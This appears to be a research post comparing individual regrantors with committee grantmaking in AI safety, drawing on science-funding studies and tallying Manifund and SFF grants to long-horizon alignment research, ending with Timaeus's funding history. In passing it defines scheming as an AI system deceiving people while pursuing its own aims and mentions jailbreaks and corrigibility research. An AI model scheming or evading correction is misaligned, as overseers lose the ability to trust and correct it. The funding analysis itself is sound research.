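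Another commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, Charles He, defended small groups of grantmakers on different grounds. He argued that good grantmakers develop whole fields as well as judging proposals, which takes years and some independence. They also have to exchange sensitive information about people, which is much easier among three to five close colleagues than among a hundred. He also thought the best experts can see things they couldn't explain to less able colleagues. If he is right, a donor who finds such an expert should give them most of the money, and long-horizon research might do best under one patient funder who believes in it. But that funder is hard to find, and researchers whose agenda didn't convince them would have nowhere else to apply.

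### How to test the claim

Separate budgets should bring more money to long-horizon or unorthodox agendas if the following conditions hold. Researchers could test most of them using grant records.

1. The regrantors' budget-weighted share for these agendas is larger than the share that the same donors' money would have brought them through another fund. Nobody can observe the second share directly, but someone could classify grants by agenda without knowing who made them, and then compare regrantors with committee-run funds in the same year.
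2. Regrantors differ in which agendas they support. If they do, unusual grants should often have a single backer, and different regrantors should back different agendas. If the same few projects attract everyone, adding budgets adds little.
3. Supporters of the agenda hold enough of the money and see the relevant proposals. A record of which regrantors read which applications would show whether an unfunded project had faced ten refusals or none.
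4. Individuals fund projects that committees have turned down more often than committees fund projects that individuals have passed over. Testing this requires data on rejected applicants, which funders rarely publish.
5. For long-horizon work, the support continues. The same research program should receive money over several years, whether from its first regrantor or from someone that regrantor persuaded.

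## What does evidence from science funding and venture capital say?

Nobody has published a controlled comparison of individual and committee grantmaking in AI safety, and the FTX trial collapsed before it could provide one. Public science agencies may not fill the gap soon either. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes a large randomised trial of funding rules as probably politically infeasible. The best evidence from other fields therefore comes from small experiments, surveys and records of what funders chose. Some of it concerns whether individuals pick more novel projects than panels do, and some concerns how well the chosen projects turned out, but very few studies measure both.

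### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

Critics of grant committees usually say that committees punish unfamiliar research. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) by changing the rules of a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or what anyone else thought of them. A librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords, and a proposal counted as novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

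The estimated gap between the least and most novel proposals was 2.7 points, after adjusting for the topic, the author's publications and features such as length. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among more ordinary proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher. The estimate comes from 689 scores given to proposals from the school's own staff, for whom the researchers had enough background information. They couldn't assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have been less promising, and the study didn't follow their outcomes.

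The evaluators worked alone, so the penalty can't have come from committee discussion. If the school had given each of the 142 evaluators a budget, most would presumably still have passed over the strangest proposals. But a few would probably have backed them, because the evaluators disagreed widely. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, although some of the disagreement was surely noise.

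Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away, probably because they noticed more of its flaws. This suggests that a theorist with a budget might not be generous to theory. But the theorist would usually know the applicant and could choose which proposals to read, and the experiment allowed neither.

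Seeing other people's opinions may make evaluators more cautious. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two field experiments in which 369 evaluators wrote 761 reviews of 97 medical research proposals. After evaluators scored a proposal on an 8- or 9-point scale, the researchers showed most of them invented scores attributed to other reviewers. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

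The difference is less certain than it looks. Evaluators who had started near the top or bottom of the scale could be shown scores in only one direction. Among those who had started in the middle, the changes were 0.63 points down and 0.56 up, too close to tell apart. When the researchers compared reviews by the same person, the gap widened again, with changes of 0.91 down and 0.51 up.

Lane and colleagues measured changes in scores but did not check whether the proposals that lost points were the novel ones. Their evaluators were also anonymous to one another, whereas Manifund's regrantors know who wrote each comment they read. Criticism from a respected colleague could easily count for more than a low score from a stranger. The experiments still give regrantors a modest reason to form an opinion before they look at anyone else's.

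### Officials who can overrule reviewers

The US government's energy research agency, ARPA-E, gives individual program directors much more power than a normal science funder does. Each director designs a program, such as one for better car batteries, collects about three outside reviews of each proposal, and recommends which proposals to fund. The head of the agency nearly always agrees. The agency keeps the review scores, so researchers can see how often directors depart from them.

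ARPA-E's program directors can depart from the ranking given by reviewers' average scores, and they do so about half the time. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and 165 finished projects. If ARPA-E had funded the same number of projects in order of average score, 55% of the finished projects would have missed the cut. If the directors had ignored the scores altogether, the figure would have been closer to 69%.

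When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to choose the one on which reviewers disagreed more. They favored proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and a hostile reviewer had little effect on their choice. This is close to what supporters of regranting hope for, though it isn't quite a preference for novelty. At the same average score, directors were more likely to fund proposals that reviewers had called "creative", but the words "novel" and "risky" made no clear difference. Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 such words, so "creative" could have stood out partly by chance.

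The projects that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the rest on early results. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication and 2.6 points more likely to lead to a patent application, and both differences could easily be chance. But the sample is too small for this to be very reassuring, since the estimate for patents is compatible with a true difference of 20 points in either direction. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have done, so we can't tell from the study whether discretion improved the portfolio.

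ARPA-E's projects received an average of $2.4 million, and its directors had several written reviews to read before overruling the reviewers, whereas a regrantor giving away $15,000 may have asked one or two friends for advice. Directors also serve short terms and can't make a career at the agency, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices. A regrantor in a field of a few thousand people might later need a job from the colleagues whose judgment she overruled.

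The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has made grants much closer in size to regrants. From 1990 to 2006, its program officers could fund small exploratory projects without outside review. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) assessed the 4,972 awards, which averaged about $54,000. It used citations, interviews and a survey of more than 4,000 grantees, 80% of whom replied.

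More than 10% of the awards had some connection to what the evaluation called transformative results. In the early 1990s, for example, an officer supported work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane, before any refereed paper had proposed the idea. The method became the basis of a new approach to sequencing. Another grant helped a researcher study how genes affect honeybee behaviour, at a time when he thought the usual funders of genome research would not consider bees.

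Wagner and Alexander thought this success rate was suspiciously high. They had read that about 3% of research projects might be expected to produce transformative results, and concluded that officers had been too cautious. But the high rate might also reflect a generous definition of success, since the assessment relied partly on what grantees and officers said about their own projects. There was no control group, so we can't tell how often ordinary NSF grants would have met the same standard.

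The evidence on novelty is also self-reported. A quarter of the grantees surveyed said they had applied largely because a review panel would have found their idea too risky, new, controversial or contrary to accepted thinking. That suggests the program attracted some unorthodox research, but the other three quarters didn't give any of those reasons much weight.

NSF's officers also made little use of their freedom to approve these grants alone. The rules let them spend up to 5% of the budget this way, but a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspected that NSF did not reward officers for taking risks. Many FTX regrantors had also been slow to use their budgets, though they may have been busy.

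Most research on selection starts with submitted applications, so it can show whether individuals approve different projects from panels but not whether they find projects that would never have been submitted. The evaluation of NSF's small grants is a partial exception, because most of those grants began with a conversation between a program officer and a researcher. Officers sometimes suggested that a scientist turn one promising part of a rejected proposal into a small project. According to the evaluation, these conversations led to many of the best grants. A regrantor who already talks to researchers every week could find projects in the same way.

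The grants often led to larger ones. About two thirds of grantees had used their results in a regular proposal or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had won funding and 9% were still waiting for a decision. That is a high success rate compared with ordinary reviewed proposals, fewer than a quarter of which NSF was funding in 2005, but the officers had presumably picked able people who would have done better than average anyway. The grants were less useful for building up a field because they were too short for most grantees to recruit and train students, and many regrants are even shorter.

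### One champion is enough

Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, in *Catching outliers*, found that some major venture capital firms will make an early-stage investment if one partner champions it, even when the others on the investment committee are less keen. An earlier version of the paper, *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), reported that "a substantial share" of the prominent American firms studied did this. The same firms require a majority, or sometimes unanimity, for later and more conventional investments.

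The partners say they do this to catch outliers. Malenko and colleagues explain this with a model in which each partner notices different qualities in a company. The best companies are often outstanding in one respect and flawed in another, so most partners will see a problem while one sees something extraordinary. If a few investments earn most of the profit, missing one of them costs more than backing several failures. Sah and Stiglitz's model also favours a low bar in that case.

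The practice shows what experienced investors believe, and their beliefs carry some weight because their own money depends on them. It doesn't show that they would earn less under majority voting. It also isn't evidence about novelty, since a partner can champion an ordinary business with an excellent founder.

The partners also see the same companies and hear one another's objections, so the champion decides with more information than a regrantor acting alone. They eventually learn which investments made money, whereas a backer of long-horizon research may not learn whether it succeeded. The venture capital practice that best fits AI safety is letting one person start something small and having a larger group decide whether it should grow. Speculation grants already work roughly like this.

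Some research funders also let a single reviewer choose a project to fund, but limit how often. The Villum Experiment, a Danish program for unconventional research, has given each reviewer one decisive vote per round since 2017. Three members of an international panel rate each anonymous application, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives a decisive vote, according to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025). Grants can reach 2 million Danish kroner (roughly $300,000) for up to two years. The Volkswagen Foundation also uses these votes, often called golden tickets, in some of its programs.

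Almost nothing is known about how well golden tickets work. Kjær and Høg (2023), in *Fun and less fun funding*, interviewed Villum grantees, who found the program less intrusive and more fun than ordinary grants. That may matter for creative work, but the program also has anonymous applications and few conditions, so the interviews can't isolate the effect of the tickets. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, expects evaluation to take many years because each round funds only a few projects that would have been rejected without a ticket.

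Feliciani also points out that timing affects how reviewers use their tickets. Reviewers who must decide before seeing the other scores may waste a ticket on a project that would have won anyway. Those who decide after the discussion can avoid this, but may be afraid to back a project once they learn that everyone else dislikes it. Speculators choose before SFF's main round, so they risk funding projects that the main round would have funded anyway.

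### Does lone support predict success?

The most direct test of the idea behind golden tickets had a discouraging result. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, used 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Because all of the review scores are public, Wang could work out which of these papers different selection rules would have accepted. Wang supposed that the conference could accept 10% more papers each year, and compared how often other researchers cited each rule's picks over the next two years.

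| Rule for choosing the extra papers | Citation rank compared with a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer far more favourable than the rest | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule adjusts for the average score to pick out papers with a single supporter rather than papers that everyone quite liked. It did about as well as random selection. Choosing the papers with the next-best average scores did 7.75 points better than this rule.

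Regranting is arguably closer to the second rule, choosing by the highest single score, because a regrantor funds what she is most excited about whether or not her colleagues agree. That rule worked almost as well as choosing by the average, but its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. This suggests that the most enthusiastic reviewers were mostly right about papers that others liked too. Similarly, among 698 pairs of papers with equal average scores, papers that at least one reviewer had thought good enough to accept ranked only 0.17 points higher than papers with no such reviewer (interval −2.6 to 2.8).

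If this carries over to grants, letting individuals decide need not lower average quality much. But one supporter's enthusiasm would not in itself be a sign that everyone else has missed something, which would weaken one of the main arguments for separate budgets. This evidence is also the closest to AI safety in subject, since many alignment researchers submit papers to the same conference.

However, citations are a poor measure of success for heterodox research. A paper on an unpopular agenda has few people to cite it, even if it is right, and two years is very little time for a new approach to win support. Wang compares average citations and warns that the result doesn't cover rare, exceptional successes, which are the main reason to have golden tickets. About 30% of the rejected papers had no findable citation record. The reviewers were also judging finished papers assigned by the conference,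 and none of them had a real ticket to use. A reviewer with only one ticket might save it for a case where she knows something that her score doesn't reflect.

Disagreement among reviewers may also be a poor guide to hidden novelty. Wang cites work by Teplitskiy and colleagues on 49 journals, which found that reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones. If so, a funder who seeks out divisive projects may end up with a more controversial portfolio without funding more original work. ARPA-E's directors had read the proposals as well as the scores, so they could tell which divisive projects were also novel.

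NSF may eventually provide better evidence. Its 2027 budget request proposes trials of golden tickets, and Wang recommends comparing the projects funded only because of a ticket with the next-best projects by average score. AI safety funders could make a similar comparison with little extra work, because SFF already has several evaluators' opinions of every group in its main round. They would need to use a better measure than citations and wait longer than two years.

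For long-horizon research, how long the money lasts may matter more than who makes the first decision. Wang thinks the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work is a 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso of a scheme that tolerated failure over many years. Azoulay and Greenblatt reported in 2025 that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health seem to penalise scientists who apply to renew a grant after changing direction. A theoretical program may have to change direction several times before it produces anything useful.

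## Which kinds of work have the regrantors and Speculators funded?

The 331 regrants on Manifund since 2023 came from 22 people and went to 201 projects. The average project received about $25,000, but the money was spread very unevenly. In the 2025 cycle, which Manifund lists grant by grant, about half of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less, and five projects received 44% of the $2.0 million.

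The table sorts that cycle's grants by type of work. Most can be classified from their titles and short descriptions, though some projects would fit in two rows.

| Type of work | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, evaluations, interpretability and software tools | $515,000 | 26% |
| Strategy, forecasting, governance and advocacy | $410,000 | 21% |
| Training, careers and shared infrastructure | $350,000 | 18% |
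| Journalism, film and public communication | $330,000 | 17% |
| Long-horizon or heterodox alignment research | $177,000 | 9% |
| Borderline cases | $63,000 | 3% |
| Everything else | $140,000 | 7% |

Evaluations test what AI models can do or tend to do, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside them. The largest recipient in the top row was Lyptus Research, which received $150,000. Forethought received $365,000, nearly nine tenths of the strategy money. Most of the training and infrastructure money went to Lightcone Infrastructure ($135,000) and Apart Research ($115,000), which helps people with technical skills publish their first safety research. The communication row includes the $100,000 feature film and $97,000 for AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI.

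Forethought alone therefore received about twice as much as all the long-horizon and heterodox alignment research put together.

### Counting slow and unpopular alignment research

The 9% depends on which grants are included in that row. To be included, a grant must pay for alignment research, or for training and meetings devoted to it. The research must also be either theory that will probably take years and doesn't rely on experiments with current models, or an approach that the main funders and laboratories mostly did not support at the time.

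This excludes evaluations, interpretability and strategy, even where a project had trouble finding money. Otherwise, a large part of Manifund's list would qualify. Seven projects meet both conditions.

| Project | Amount | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal research and interventions | $80,000 | Larsen, Mangla, Kidd |
| Synthesizing Standalone World-Models | $40,000 | Larsen |
| PIBBSS | $25,000 | Leech |
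| Groundless Alignment Residency | $15,000 | Ngo |
| Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics | $10,000 | Leech |
| Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar | $5,000 | Ngo |
| Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars | $2,000 | Kidd |

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings ideas from other sciences into alignment research. It is the most debatable entry because it also supports some fairly conventional work. Without it, the total would be $152,000, or just under 8%.

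Three more projects might qualify. Regrantors gave $30,000 to Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), which works on aligning advanced AI with the interests of nonhuman animals. Few AI safety funders pay for that work, but it isn't especially slow or theoretical. Regrantors also gave $21,000 for "model tinkering" by the researcher thebes and $12,000 for a project on systems that "give a damn". Including all three brings the total to $240,000, or 12%. Also counting Forethought's research on superintelligence as long-horizon alignment work would raise the share to 30%, so the result depends much more on that decision than on any of the small grants.

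Whether a grant counts also depends on its date. When four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in 2023, its approach was new and had few backers, so the grant would probably have counted. It made up about 5% of what Manifund's regrantors gave before the 2025 cycle. By 2025 Timaeus had support from several funders, and a new grant to it would have been a borderline case.

Regrantors seem to have gone against the large funders more often outside alignment research, as they did with Lightcone. Leech placed Apart among entry-level programs that often struggle to get institutional money. Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*, which he thought funders had overlooked. These three projects received $320,000 from regrantors, almost twice as much as the seven in the table. A regrantor who wants to fund something neglected has many choices besides theory, most of them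 easier for a non-specialist to judge.

Some also changed their minds about what to fund. Hobbhahn had planned to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system deceives people while pursuing its own aims. He instead gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone, and openly acknowledged that this departed from his plan.

### Who made the unusual grants

Five regrantors made all the grants to the seven projects. The table shows how much each of them added to the 9% share.

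| Regrantor | Share of all money | Fraction of own grants to the seven projects | Added to the total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen | 5% | 80% | 4.0 points |
| Gavin Leech | 8% | 21% | 1.8 points |
| Lauren Mangla | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points |
| Richard Ngo | 6% | 17% | 1.0 point |
| Ryan Kidd | 11% | 6% | 0.6 points |
| Everyone else | 65% | 0% | 0 points |

Larsen gave $80,000 of the $177,000. If Manifund had given his budget to someone with no interest in this kind of work, the seven projects' share would have been about 5%. If he and Nanda had swapped budgets but kept their own tastes, it would have been about 23%. The 23% is probably too high, because Larsen might not have found $360,000 worth of such projects he liked. Still, changing who held one of the larger budgets could have done more for unusual research than adding several regrantors with the same mix of interests as the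 existing ones.

Nanda and Becker, the two regrantors with the most money, were among those who gave nothing to the seven projects. Together they made 40% of the cycle's grants by value. Nanda's technical grants mostly supported interpretability, his own field, or closely related experiments. Becker's leaned towards measuring what AI systems can do, in keeping with his early wariness of choosing between research agendas.

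Most of the cycle's money went to projects backed by more than one regrantor, but six of these seven projects had only one backer each, and four different people backed those six. So the regrantors chose somewhat independently here. The exception was the acausal research project, which had three backers and received 45% of the $177,000.

The numbers are too small to support much more. One more $40,000 grant would raise the share by two percentage points, and there may have been many good theoretical projects that no regrantor saw.

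### What the Speculators chose

The first speculation grants SFF announced went to a much wider range of causes. SFF lists 24 grants worth $1.7 million, including support for a cave exploration society and the Modern Agriculture Foundation. The largest recipient was the Language Model Safety Fund, which received $340,000 in two grants. The only clear case of unorthodox alignment research was $100,000 for Roman Yampolskiy's group at the University of Louisville, or 6% of the money. A $50,000 grant to the Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, is borderline, and counting it would raise the share to 9%.

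Eight of the 24 grants, worth $190,000 in total, went to mathematics, science and computing education. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson was one of the first Speculators and had a $200,000 budget. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) put education for gifted children first on his list of interests. SFF doesn't say which Speculator made which grant, but the match in subject and amount suggests that most or all of the eight were his.

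Aaronson asked readers of his blog to suggest charities, preferably small and unappreciated ones. They had a week to send a pitch, which could be as short as a paragraph. If he liked a pitch, he would set aside part of his budget for the charity, provided it then applied to SFF and no other Speculator funded it first. SFF's rules excluded political advocacy groups and made it difficult to support charities outside the United States and Britain.

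He also said that he did not plan to focus on AI risk, because other people at SFF already covered it well and he expected to have no advantage there. He ruled out quantum computing research, his own field, because governments and companies already paid for it. His reasoning about where his money would add something was sensible, but it moved his budget away from alignment altogether. Spreading funding decisions across many people can add variety between causes just as easily as within alignment research, and SFF's first list shows much more variety between causes.

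Speculation grants have since become larger and more focused on AI. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF's two main rounds in 2022 distributed about $18 million, more than ten times the announced speculation grants. In 2025, groups that were later recommended for funding had speculation grants totalling $7.7 million, more than a fifth of the $34.3 million recommended in that round. That total includes about $0.9 million that SFF later turned into matching pledges.

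Eight recipients on SFF's 2025 list fit the same rule, if the two grants to the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) count as one. Most of them work on the mathematical theory of agents.

| Recipient | Speculation grant | Total recommended |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $20,000 | $1,014,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $20,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $200,000 | $258,000 |
| AFFINE | $20,000 | $244,000 |
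| David Lorell | $130,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| Live Theory | $30,000 | $128,000 |
| **Total** | **$680,000** | **$2,809,000** |
| **Share of all money** | **9%** | **8%** |

The Speculators and the Recommenders thus devoted almost the same share of their money to this research. Speculators gave 79% of that money to three individuals, Wentworth, Lorell and Payor, while the Recommenders gave those three only a quarter of it and put over a third into PIBBSS. Excluding PIBBSS, the share devoted to this research barely changes for the Speculators, at 8.6%, but falls to 5.2% for the Recommenders.

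That difference may understate how much more willing the Speculators were to fund unusual work. The list includes a speculation grant only if the Recommenders later recommended funding for the same group. It therefore omits any grant to a theorist whom every Recommender then rejected, and heterodox researchers are probably more likely than most to be rejected in this way. The small grants are also hard to interpret, since the $20,000 for the Eisenstat program may have been meant only to get it into the main round.

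### How the main round compares

In the main round, as on Manifund, much of the money for such work came from a few people. The three Recommenders on SFF's Freedom Track accounted for $1.75 million of the $2.81 million. They recommended 12.5% of their money for such work, compared with about 5% for the six Recommenders on the Main Track and nothing for the three on the Fairness Track. However, most of the gap between the Freedom and Main tracks comes from PIBBSS, for which the Freedom Track recommended just over $1 million. Excluding PIBBSS, both tracks gave about 5%.

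Most of the money for PIBBSS, $994,000, was also a matching pledge, as was $70,000 of Live Theory's recommendation. Long-horizon and heterodox alignment research received about 7% of the round's money that was not in matching pledges.

A broader count of the SFF round adds eight organisations:

- Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group ($706,000)
- Timaeus ($276,000)
- Topos Institute ($220,000)
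- Center on Long-Term Risk ($200,000)
- Meaning Alignment Institute ($149,000)
- Mathematical Metaphysics Institute ($85,000)
- CaML ($83,000)
- ALTER ($82,000)

Some of them do theoretical work alongside other things, and others take approaches that are unusual but not clearly out of favour.

| Funding | Total | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrantors, 2025 cycle | $2.0 million | 9% | 12% |
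| SFF's first announced speculation grants | $1.7 million | 6% | 9% |
| SFF speculation grants to recommended groups, 2025 | $7.7 million | 9% | 15% |
| SFF recommendations, 2025 | $34.3 million | 8% | 13% |

MIRI is the hardest organisation to classify, because it had turned mainly to public communication and policy by 2025. Counting SFF's $1.6 million recommendation for MIRI and the $215,000 the Speculators had given it as alignment research would bring both funders' broad shares to 18%.

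These are shares of all the money each funder gave, including money for other causes. Excluding the other causes makes only a modest difference for SFF. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the recommended organisations from their websites and estimated that AI work received about $29.4 million. SFF's narrow share of that amount is nearly 10%. The estimate could range from $28.2 million to $30.6 million, depending on how one treats organisations that work in several areas. That uncertainty of $2.5 million is almost as large as the entire narrow count.

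The S-Process works much like a set of budgets, so the similarity between the rows is not strong evidence that individual budgets make no difference.

SFF recommended $63.1 million in its 2026 main round, of which Tallinn provided $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. To give this research the same 8% as in 2025, the Recommenders would have needed to find about $5.2 million of it to fund, which is a lot for a field with so few established groups. The Freedom Track became the largest part of the round, with $31.2 million in recommendations, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

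These totals depend on individual people, as a change to the 2026 list shows. Manifund reports that in October SFF withdrew its recommendation for Wentworth, saying that he had made public statements contrary to its values. SFF had already paid him a speculation grant before the main round ended. In 2025 he accounted for 9% of the long-horizon and heterodox money in SFF's round and 29% of the corresponding speculation grants.

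### Comparison with larger and more centralised funders

The best available breakdown of Coefficient Giving's technical grants covers 2024, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted the grants mostly by their names and found that 68% of the $28 million given so far that year went to evaluations and benchmarks. The other 32%, about $9 million, went to everything else, including interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and theory. The published summary doesn't list theory separately, but its share must have been well below 32%.

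That analysis left out policy grants and included field-building. On roughly the same basis, Manifund's regrantors gave about 16% of their money in the 2025 cycle to the seven unusual projects. This was probably a larger share than Open Philanthropy gave to comparable research in 2024. But the regrantors had much less money to give, and Open Philanthropy could have matched the $177,000 they gave these projects with 0.6% of its $28 million.

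The 2024 figures are also unusual. Most of the evaluation money came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's technical grants outside evaluations totaled $62 million in 2022 and $43 million in 2023, and the analysis projected only $11 million for 2024. A theorist would have had much better prospects with Open Philanthropy in 2022 than in 2024.

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant for Resolution is about 16% of the $1 billion it expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. If all of Resolution's research counts as long-horizon, this one centrally made grant means that Coefficient Giving is putting a larger share of its AI safety spending into long-horizon research than any of the schemes in the table. The grant is also about 900 times as large as the total that Manifund's regrantors gave the seven projects.

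Whether it should count is less clear. Resolution's rigorous alignment research may well take years, but it can hardly be heterodox when the largest funder has just given Resolution its biggest AI safety grant ever. If "heterodox" is defined by what the main funders favour, Coefficient Giving will always appear to fund very little heterodox work, because its own support is enough to make an approach popular, so only the long-horizon part of the rule gives a fair comparison.

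Repeating the analysis for 2026 with Coefficient Giving's public grants database would also give a misleading answer. The database listed 75 grants from its main AI fund for the year, worth $241 million in total, but omitted three grants that together are worth about as much. These were the grant for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for Tsimerman's institute.

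LTFF, whose managers scored applications together, would be a closer match for Manifund in grant size. Its grants were typically $10,000 to $150,000, and until 2024 it made 100 to 200 a year. But in 2025 it made only 20, worth $1.2 million in total, so a single $60,000 grant to a theorist would have changed the share of its money going to theory by five percentage points.

At the FTX Future Fund, too, central reviewers seem to have given theory a larger share of their AI money than the regrantors did. Levine's grant was 30% of the AI money from the open call, while the one clear theory regrant was under 2% of the regrantors' AI money. Each figure is based on a single grant.

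Funders can also reserve money for an unusual agenda. Lightcone Infrastructure runs a fund for research on corrigibility, the study of AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. The fund, managed by Max Harms, awarded $207,000 in grants and prizes in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly all of that would count under the rule, and it is more than Manifund's regrantors gave the seven projects in fifteen months. Harms controls a budget, much like a regrantor, but the money was already reserved for corrigibility research.

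### Would someone else have paid?

None of these tallies shows how much of the money was additional. Manifund's pages show only what each project raised on the platform, which can make regrantors' funding look more decisive than it was. Regrantors provided all $365,000 that Forethought raised there in the 2025 cycle, but SFF's 2025 round also recommended $103,000 for Forethought, which the Manifund total doesn't include.

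It can be hard to work out how much a small grant added. Leech gave PIBBSS $25,000 in December 2025, when SFF was offering to match up to $994,000 of other donations to PIBBSS, dollar for dollar, until the end of June 2026. If PIBBSS had not yet raised enough to claim the full pledge, Leech's grant could have brought it $50,000. If other donors would have used up the pledge anyway, the grant added only $25,000. If the grant made another donor less inclined to give, it added less than that.

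The case that the acausal research grants were additional is stronger. Macroscopic funds work on cooperation between advanced AI systems and planned to give away up to $100 million in 2026 across all of its causes. But it looks for most of its grants itself and doesn't respond to most proposals. Its grants also start at $100,000, so it rarely has reason to consider a request as small as the $80,000 that the project's three regrantors gave in total over eight months. A larger request might have interested Macroscopic, but someone would first have had to bring the project to its attention.

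Larsen's $40,000 regrant for standalone world-models in November 2025 probably replaced even less funding from other sources. LTFF had been an obvious place for an independent researcher to request that amount, but by then it was making very few grants. In 2023, the same regrant would have been much more likely to go to work that LTFF was about to fund.

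## Does a small first grant lead to lasting support?

Long-horizon research needs years of salary. Chen estimates that $10,000 covers one or two months of a researcher's pay, so five years of work would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per person, or 20 to 40 regrants of average size. Regrantors can start such research, but the case for regranting depends on other funders continuing it with later, usually larger grants (follow-on funding).

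Manifund's best example is Timaeus, whose founders received about $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Three years later Timaeus merged into Resolution, a non-profit to which Coefficient Giving has committed $160 million. It is hard to know how much of this the regrantors caused.

### What developmental interpretability tries to do

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it makes few errors. Most interpretability researchers study the finished network. Developmental interpretability researchers study it throughout training, on the theory that a structure is easier to understand if you have watched it form. The founders suspected that important structures appear in phase transitions, fairly sudden reorganisations like water freezing. If researchers could detect these, they might catch a dangerous capability or value while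 it was still developing.

The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a solution is. It is low when many small changes to the weights leave the network's performance intact. For an idealised learner that has seen n examples, the best type of solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

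n × L + λ × log n,

where L is the solution's average error. Since n grows much faster than log n, a simple but less accurate solution can win early in training and lose to a more complex, more accurate one later.

Timaeus and its collaborators found this pattern in small networks trained to infer a numerical rule from examples. When trained on an intermediate number of rules, the networks first learned a general method, then replaced it with a more complex solution that memorised those rules.

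When Timaeus launched, it said the strongest criticism of its approach was that, although phase transitions do happen, nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment work. The criticism was partly right. Larger networks did not change as sharply as toy ones, although the learning coefficient still showed stages that were not visible in the error rate. By early 2025, according to Timaeus (2025), the team could estimate the coefficient in models with billions of parameters but had not yet shown that any of this work made AI systems safer.

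The project suited a small grant unusually well. The original proposal on Manifund was for six months of funding to find out whether the approach was viable, with papers promised at the end. Other funders could look at the results within a year. A mathematician who needs five years to prove a theorem about agents would have no comparable results to show them that soon.

### From $143,000 to $160 million

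| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Late 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 |
| 2024 | Second project on Manifund | $80,680 |
| 2024 | SFF | $343,000 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | SFF | $276,000 |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million |

Published accounts differ on several of these amounts. They put the first grant at $142,000, $143,000 or $145,000. For the second, Richardson reports $500,000, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 from its own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants, a separate round also funded mostly by Tallinn. The accounts differ most for 2025. Manifund (2026) mentions two grants from Coefficient Giving, of $2 million and $1.5 million, while Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two January grants totaling $1,557,000.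 Manifund may have counted that pair as one grant and included a later one. The table also leaves out money from LTFF, the UK AI Security Institute and another fund, AISTOF, because they have not published separate amounts.

Tallinn was Timaeus's largest funder between the first regrant and Open Philanthropy's grants seventeen months later. He provided about $800,000, compared with roughly $224,000 through Manifund. Regrantors also gave much less the second time. In 2024 Timaeus asked Manifund's users for $670,000 to apply its methods to four safety problems and received $80,680.

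In the final report on that project, Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Hoogland explained that the team had dropped part of the plan because of the shortfall and changing priorities. It did not build the proposed detector for hidden behaviours in a model, though someone else later completed a similar project, and it never started a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Some of the other work led to published papers, but Timaeus left one project unpublished because other researchers had already reached its main ideas. By then larger funders were paying most of the salaries, whereas a theorist without such funders would have had to stop.

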